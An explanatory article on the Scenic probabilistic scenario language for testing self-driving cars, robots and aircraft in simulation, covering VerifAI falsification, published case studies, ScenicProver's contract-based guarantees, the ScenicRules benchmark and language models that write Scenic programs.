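Scenic's guide includes an example in which a lead car brakes for a trash can and the ego car behind it must brake too. The ego starts 10 to 15 m behind the lead car and brakes whenever another car is within 12 m. So on a straight road, the ego brakes from the first step in about 40% of scenes, before the lead car has reacted to the trash can. An engineer who wanted only sudden braking would have to start the ego farther back or add a requirement.

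Scenic's interface to Webots, the simulator used in the robot vacuum test, works with any Webots world. One of Fremont and colleagues' programs creates a field of rubble for a Mars rover. It places a rock between two pipes that the rover can't climb, in a gap 1.2 times the rover's width, so the rover's planner has to evaluate a route over the rock. Vin and colleagues' hidden-car scenario also runs in Webots. *Scenic for ROS* (Torfah, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presented Scenic to developers who use ROS, a widely used set of software for robots.

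### One program, several simulators

A program written for Scenic's general driving library can run in any simulator whose interface supports that library. The program in which the badly parked car pulls out is one of these. The following command runs it for 200 steps in Scenic's own simple physics simulator:

```
scenic examples/driving/badlyParkedCarPullingIn.scenic \
    --2d --simulate --time 200 \
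    --model scenic.simulators.newtonian.driving_model
```

To use CARLA, the user starts it and changes the last line to `--model scenic.simulators.carla.model`. The program stays the same. If the new simulator lacks the map, the user selects another map on the command line.

The runs won't be identical, since each simulator has its own physics. A program also loses this flexibility if it uses features specific to one simulator, as the trash-can example does by specifying a particular CARLA model of a Lincoln sedan.

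### Current interfaces

By December 2026, the Python Package Index offered Scenic 3.1.1. The main additions came in version 3.1.0, whose notes are in Scenic's code repository. That version added an interface to MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator that can run at up to 1,500 frames per second on an ordinary PC, according to MetaDrive's documentation. It also has an experimental system for sensors in CARLA and MetaDrive, and its `record` statement can save data from each step directly to files.

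Another addition makes it easier to create bad drivers by letting a program hand a car over to CARLA's autopilot and set what percentage of traffic lights, signs and pedestrians it ignores.

The release notes and Scenic's *Supported Simulators* page indicate the following state of the interfaces:

| Simulator | Use | State |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in Newtonian | Quick checks of driving scenarios | Extended in 3.1 with moving pedestrians |
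| CARLA | Driving | Tested with versions 0.9.9 to 0.9.16 |
| MetaDrive | Fast driving simulation | New in 3.1 |
| Webots | Robots and 3D scenes | General interface works; two older world models need the 2018 version |
| X-Plane | Aircraft taxiing | Ships with VerifAI instead of Scenic |
| Grand Theft Auto V | Still images of cars | Needs a separate plugin |
| LGSVL | Driving | Interface remains; simulator discontinued |

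LG stopped active development of its LGSVL simulator at the start of 2022. Scenic 3's documentation still gives installation steps for it, but CARLA or MetaDrive is a safer choice for a new project. The documentation for CARLA's newer version, which is based on Unreal Engine 5, also has a guide to Scenic, but the Scenic 3.1.0 notes list no tests with that version.

### Searching for failures with VerifAI

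Drawing scenarios at random shows how often a system fails. An engineer who mainly wants to find failures can search for them instead, which is called falsification. VerifAI, a toolkit from the same Berkeley group, does this with Scenic programs. The engineer supplies a program, the system to test and a specification the system should satisfy. VerifAI picks values for the scenario's parameters, runs the simulation, calculates a robustness value and records the result.

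The specification has to be separate from the program's requirements. If the engineer wrote "always stay more than 5 m from the other car" as a Scenic requirement, Scenic would throw away every run in which the system failed.

VerifAI can choose the parameter values at random or with a Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly over the allowed ranges. It can also base its choices on the results of earlier runs. Cross-entropy optimization, for example, starts with a broad distribution over a car's speed and gradually shifts it toward the speeds that led to the lowest robustness values. This can find failures faster, but the share of failing runs then no longer shows how common failures are in the original scenario.

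Fremont and colleagues used a scenario in CARLA to test a driving agent on a right turn at an intersection. The agent's light turns green as it approaches, but a car on the crossing road runs a red light, and the agent has to yield or turn ahead of it. The crossing car slows down if it gets too close to a car in front. The agent has a planner and a controller but no perception system, so its failures are errors of planning or control.

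The program varied three things. It picked a random four-way intersection and gave the crossing car a speed between 5 and 12 m/s. The light changed when the distance between the cars fell to a random value between 10 and 30 m. (The 2020 preprint gives 10 to 20 m, which doesn't fit its own finding that most failures occurred between 15 and 25 m. The published article has the wider range.)

The specification required the two cars to stay more than 5 m apart at all times. Under the usual definition, the robustness value is the smallest distance during the run minus 5, so a run in which the cars get as close as 3 m scores −2. A negative value doesn't necessarily mean that the cars collided.

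VerifAI ran 2,000 simulations on each of two CARLA maps, using the same Scenic code. The agent violated the specification in about 21% of runs on Town05 and 17% on Town03. With this many runs, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. On both maps, the distance at which the light changed affected the results most.

The shape of the intersection also mattered. The agent failed most often where the roads had four lanes and the turning radius was about 6.5 m. Fremont and colleagues tested it again at such intersections and found that the agent and the crossing car often merged into the same lane at the same time.

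## What Scenic has been used for and what the tests found

### A car detector in a video game

The first published experiments with Scenic, from 2019, tested SqueezeDet, a small neural network that draws a box around each car it finds in an image. Fremont and colleagues trained and tested it on scenes from Grand Theft Auto V. They measured precision, the share of the network's boxes that match a car, and recall, the share of cars that the network finds.

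Researchers first trained the car-detection network on 4,000 images of ordinary traffic, then compared its performance on sunny scenes at noon and rainy scenes at midnight. Precision fell from 85.7% in the sunny scenes to 72.8% in the rainy ones, while recall fell only from 94.3% to 92.8%. In the rainy scenes, the network still found almost all the cars but drew many more boxes that matched no car. Rain was less common than sunshine in the training images, which may explain the difference.

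In the next experiment, Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 images from "Driving in the Matrix", a set of screenshots that other researchers had taken while the game's own AI drove around. Its precision was lower on scenes in which one car partly hides another. They then replaced 250 of the training images (5%) with images of overlapping cars from a short Scenic program. Averaged over eight training runs, precision on overlapping cars rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, and precision on the original kind of image stayed at about 73%. Results varied between runs by ±6.1 points before the change and ±3.2 after it. If these figures are standard deviations, the gain is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

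The last experiment started from one failure. The network had reported three cars in an image that showed a single car from behind. Fremont and colleagues wrote variants of the scene that each changed some features and kept the rest, and generated 150 images from each. Precision on the original image was 33.3%. It rose only to 50.5% when they changed the background, but to 80.3% when they changed the car's model and colour. Further variants showed that the viewing angle and the car's closeness to the camera also mattered, and that the model made little difference when the car was close. They therefore wrote a scenario with close cars of any model and used it to replace 400 of the 4,000 training images:

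| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Crops, flips and blurs of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Close cars | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

Training on images of close cars raised precision by 4.5 points and lowered recall by about one point. Ordinary augmentation made the network worse, but it was a weak baseline because all 400 of its images were made from a single picture. The test images in all these experiments came from the game, so the results don't show whether the detector also improved on real photographs.

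### A Boeing aircraft and a car on a test track

Scenic's developers later applied the same cycle of finding, explaining and fixing failures to an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway's centreline. They defined the runway scenarios in Scenic and ran them in the flight simulator X-Plane. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (Fremont and colleagues, 2020) reports that they retrained the network after analysing its failures, then validated the result. Unlike SqueezeDet, which only had to label still images, the taxiing network affects its own later input, because its errors steer the aircraft off course and change the camera's view.

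In a second industrial study, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked whether simulated failures also happen in reality. They tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software, at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in California. They also built a detailed copy of part of the site in the LGSVL simulator.

In one test scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and walks on. The Scenic program varied the pedestrian's starting delay (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, so a violation in front of the car is a near miss or a collision,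 but a violation at its side can leave more than a metre between the car and the pedestrian.

Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2% violated the specification. The team chose seven cases for the track: two that had failed in simulation, three that had passed but were close to failures, and two that had passed comfortably. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Setup took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day. At a failure rate of 2%, randomly chosen cases would have produced about one failure for every two days of track testing.

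| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Passed | 15 | 1 (6.7%) |

One of the five repeated failures was a collision with the dummy. The one unsafe run among the simulated passes came from a case close to the failures. With so few runs, the true share of simulated failures that recur could plausibly be from about 25% to 90%. The difference between the two rows is harder to explain by chance, although several runs repeated the same case, so the runs aren't fully independent.

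Individual track runs often differed from the simulation. In one case, the closest distance was 5.85 m in simulation but 1.94 m in one track run. In another, it ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m across five track runs. Part of the variation came from the equipment, which required someone to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To separate out such causes, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again using the timings recorded on the track. The paths still differed by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds where they were furthest apart. The researchers considered this too much for simulation alone to guarantee the real car's safety.

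The recordings also suggested why Apollo failed. In four of the six unsafe runs, it kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and driving on. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

A year later, the group tested Apollo 6.0 for a competition, this time only in simulation. *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI* (Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the ten scenarios they wrote, based on a report by the US road-safety agency NHTSA. Apollo ran into the car in front, got stuck at stop signs and ignored pedestrians that appeared on its own display. Some of the violation counts can be misleading. For example, every run of the parallel-parking scenario broke a rule that car centres must stay 5 m apart, but a car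 can hardly back into a space between parked cars without coming that close.

The competition also compared two ways of choosing tests. A Halton sequence spreads tests evenly across the possible cases, while a "multi-armed bandit" method balances unexplored cases against those similar to earlier failures. When an oncoming car drifted into Apollo's lane, 47 of the 53 runs chosen by the bandit method violated the distance rule, compared with 30 of the 76 chosen by the Halton sequence. When a pedestrian crossed during a left turn, the bandit method found no violations in 58 runs, while the Halton sequence found five in 60. Viswanadha and colleagues suspected that the bandit method had too few runs to learn from.

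The Boeing and GoMentum studies document industrial use, but both were research projects with Scenic's own developers. They show that Scenic can work on industrial systems, but not that a company uses it routinely. Staff from LG's research laboratory and the motoring organisation AAA co-authored the GoMentum study. Toyota appears only as a funder. A company's funding, or its later hiring of one of Scenic's authors, doesn't show that it uses Scenic.

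### Combining simulation with proofs

If a system passes enough random simulations, a standard statistical formula gives a lower bound on its true pass rate. The bound improves slowly, and any change to the system means starting again. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reduces the simulation needed by dividing the system into components.

The engineer writes a contract for each component, stating what the component guarantees under certain assumptions. For example, a laser sensor's contract may guarantee that its distance readings are accurate as long as there is no rain or snow. ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence that a contract holds: a proof checked by the software Lean 4, a set of simulations, or an assumption that the engineer assigns a probability. It then combines the contracts into a guarantee for the whole system. If one contract holds with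 probability at least 99% and another with probability at least 96%, both hold with probability at least 95%, since their failure rates add to at most 5%.

Vin and colleagues first applied this to a simplified emergency braking system that must keep a minimum distance from the car in front. The system uses the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar is assumed to be within the permitted error when the car in front is wide enough, and the laser when the air is clear. Nothing is assumed about the camera. When both conditions hold, at least two of the readings are within the permitted error, so the median must be too. These scenes, 35% of the total, need no simulation, so all the simulation time can go to the other 65%.

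The second system is a simulated drone that flies along a wall in wind, using satellite positioning and a camera-based position estimate. Here the assumed guarantees cover 53% of scenes. The table gives the lower bounds on the probability that each system meets its specification after 8 hours of simulation:

| System | Whole-system testing | ScenicProver | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
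| Drone | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

ScenicProver gave a better bound than 8 hours of whole-system testing after 15 minutes for emergency braking and after 4 hours for the drone. A higher bound doesn't mean the system became safer. In the drone study, skipping 53% of scenes let the same simulation time cover about 2.1 times as many scenes, and the failure rate that the evidence couldn't rule out fell by about the same factor, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

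These bounds depend on the assumptions. Besides the sensor guarantees, Vin and colleagues assumed that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99% of the time, so the bound for emergency braking could never exceed 99%. The sensors are also simplified. In the braking study, the camera outputs the true distance plus a little random noise and uses no neural network. The guarantees apply only to the simulated systems, and the GoMentum runs show how much a real vehicle's behavior can differ from its simulation.

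Writing the braking proofs by hand took considerable time, but Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone, a system of similar complexity, in a few minutes. Using an AI doesn't weaken the guarantee, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove from the contracts and Lean checks every proof.

### A benchmark and an outside toolchain

Self-driving cars often have to break one rule to keep another, such as leaving their lane to avoid a fallen cyclist. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) built *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for such conflicts, at Berkeley and Iowa State University, with partial funding from Nissan. It ranks 19 rules, from avoiding collisions to passenger comfort. Breaking a rule carries a penalty of 2^m points, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. In a strict ranking, breaking one rule therefore outweighs breaking all the rules below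 it combined.

An initial ranking of the rules agreed with people's choices between pairs of driving paths 80.9% of the time. Individual people matched the majority only about 84% of the time, so even a perfect ranking couldn't do much better.

The benchmark has 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California. The team ran each scenario 30 times in MetaDrive with two driving agents, a rule-based planner and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Depending on the agent and the type of scenario, 77% to 99% of runs broke at least one rule. Many violations may be minor, because the rules include staying near the centre of the lane and avoiding jerky movements. The weighted scores, where 1 means breaking every rule, are more informative. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, the planner broke a rule in 99.3% of runs and the trained policy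 in 96.5%, but their average scores were 0.470 and 0.252.

Outside the Berkeley group, Ito and Azumi (2026) of Saitama University used Scenic in *VAST* to study whether roadside sensors help a self-driving car at intersections with blind corners. They chose it over OpenSCENARIO, the industry standard, because random distributions and both hard and soft requirements are central to Scenic, and because they found its Python-like code easier to read and learn. OpenSCENARIO 1.x describes fully specified scenarios, though version 2.0 added constraints. Ito and Azumi didn't run the same tests in both languages.

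To use Scenic, they had to write a map converter, because their driving software, Autoware, uses the Lanelet2 format, which Scenic can't read. They also had to extend Autoware's scenario runner, which accepted only OpenSCENARIO.

A further test compared two Scenic scenarios with 25 runs each. The first placed another car anywhere on the approach to the intersection and released it after a random delay. The second placed it near the intersection and released it as the test car approached. Dangerously close encounters occurred in 40% of runs of the first scenario and 80% of runs of the second. This shows the value of a well-aimed scenario, but the test didn't compare Scenic with another language. Generating a scene took less than 0.1 seconds even with 16 other vehicles, while each simulation took roughly 100 to 155 seconds, so rejection sampling adds almost nothing to the total time for scenarios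 like these.

In a separate test with a car running a red light, Ito and Azumi found that roadside data cut collisions from 78% to 40% of runs, with 50 runs in each condition. The data gave the exact positions of other vehicles with no network delay, so a real system would probably benefit less.

### Scenic programs written by language models

Chang and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash draft the programs for their near-accidents. Each took about 30 seconds and typically needed minor corrections by a person. Several groups have tried to automate this work fully, but their success rates measure different things. A program can compile, meaning Scenic accepts its syntax, but fail to produce a simulation, and a simulation can run but not match the description.

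In *David vs. Goliath* (2025), Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues measured all three with 13 language models and 30 scenario descriptions. They point out that a file containing only comments would compile. The earlier work they summarise includes ScenicNL (2024), a Berkeley system that turns crash reports into Scenic programs, and a study by Xu. In Xu's study, a small model trained on Scenic code produced programs that compiled 99.9% of the time but yielded a simulation only 58.7% of the time.

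Two newer systems divide the task into steps. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) generates a program one part at a time, giving the model relevant code and documentation for each part. Its tests covered 123 scenarios, many of them from vehicle regulations. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) has the model fill in a structured form from a crash report and its sketch. A fixed template then turns the form into a Scenic program, so the model has little opportunity to make syntax errors.

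| Work | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ScenicNL | 90% | Correct syntax |
| Bauerfeind and colleagues, GPT-4o | 86.7% | Program compiles |
| The same programs | 70% | Program produces a simulation |
| GPT-4o in the expert study | 52.8 out of 100 | Experts' rating; reference programs scored 93.8 |
| Gao and colleagues | 76.4% | Program compiles |
| Safa and colleagues | 97–100% | Details taken from the report match a human-made reference |

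Gao and colleagues also report a "framework accuracy" of 58.2%, a separate score for the whole system. In their tests, the output of two earlier methods compiled only 30.1% and 16.3% of the time.

The results of Bauerfeind and colleagues show that counting only programs that run can be misleading. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a very small model, produced a simulation for 83% of the descriptions, more than GPT-4o did, but its scenes often left out important elements or added things nobody had asked for. Across the five models that experts rated, the share of programs that produced a simulation tracked the experts' scores less closely than any other measure tested. The five models' combined score from the experts fell from 337 of 500 possible points on easy scenarios to 120 on hard ones.

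GPT-4o wrote no programs that compiled when it was given only a description. With three similar examples in the prompt, 66.7% of its programs compiled, and adding Scenic's documentation and step-by-step instructions raised this to 86.7%. This suggests that the model struggled mainly because it was unfamiliar with Scenic, which has little public code. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current models write much better code, so the compilation rates are probably out of date.
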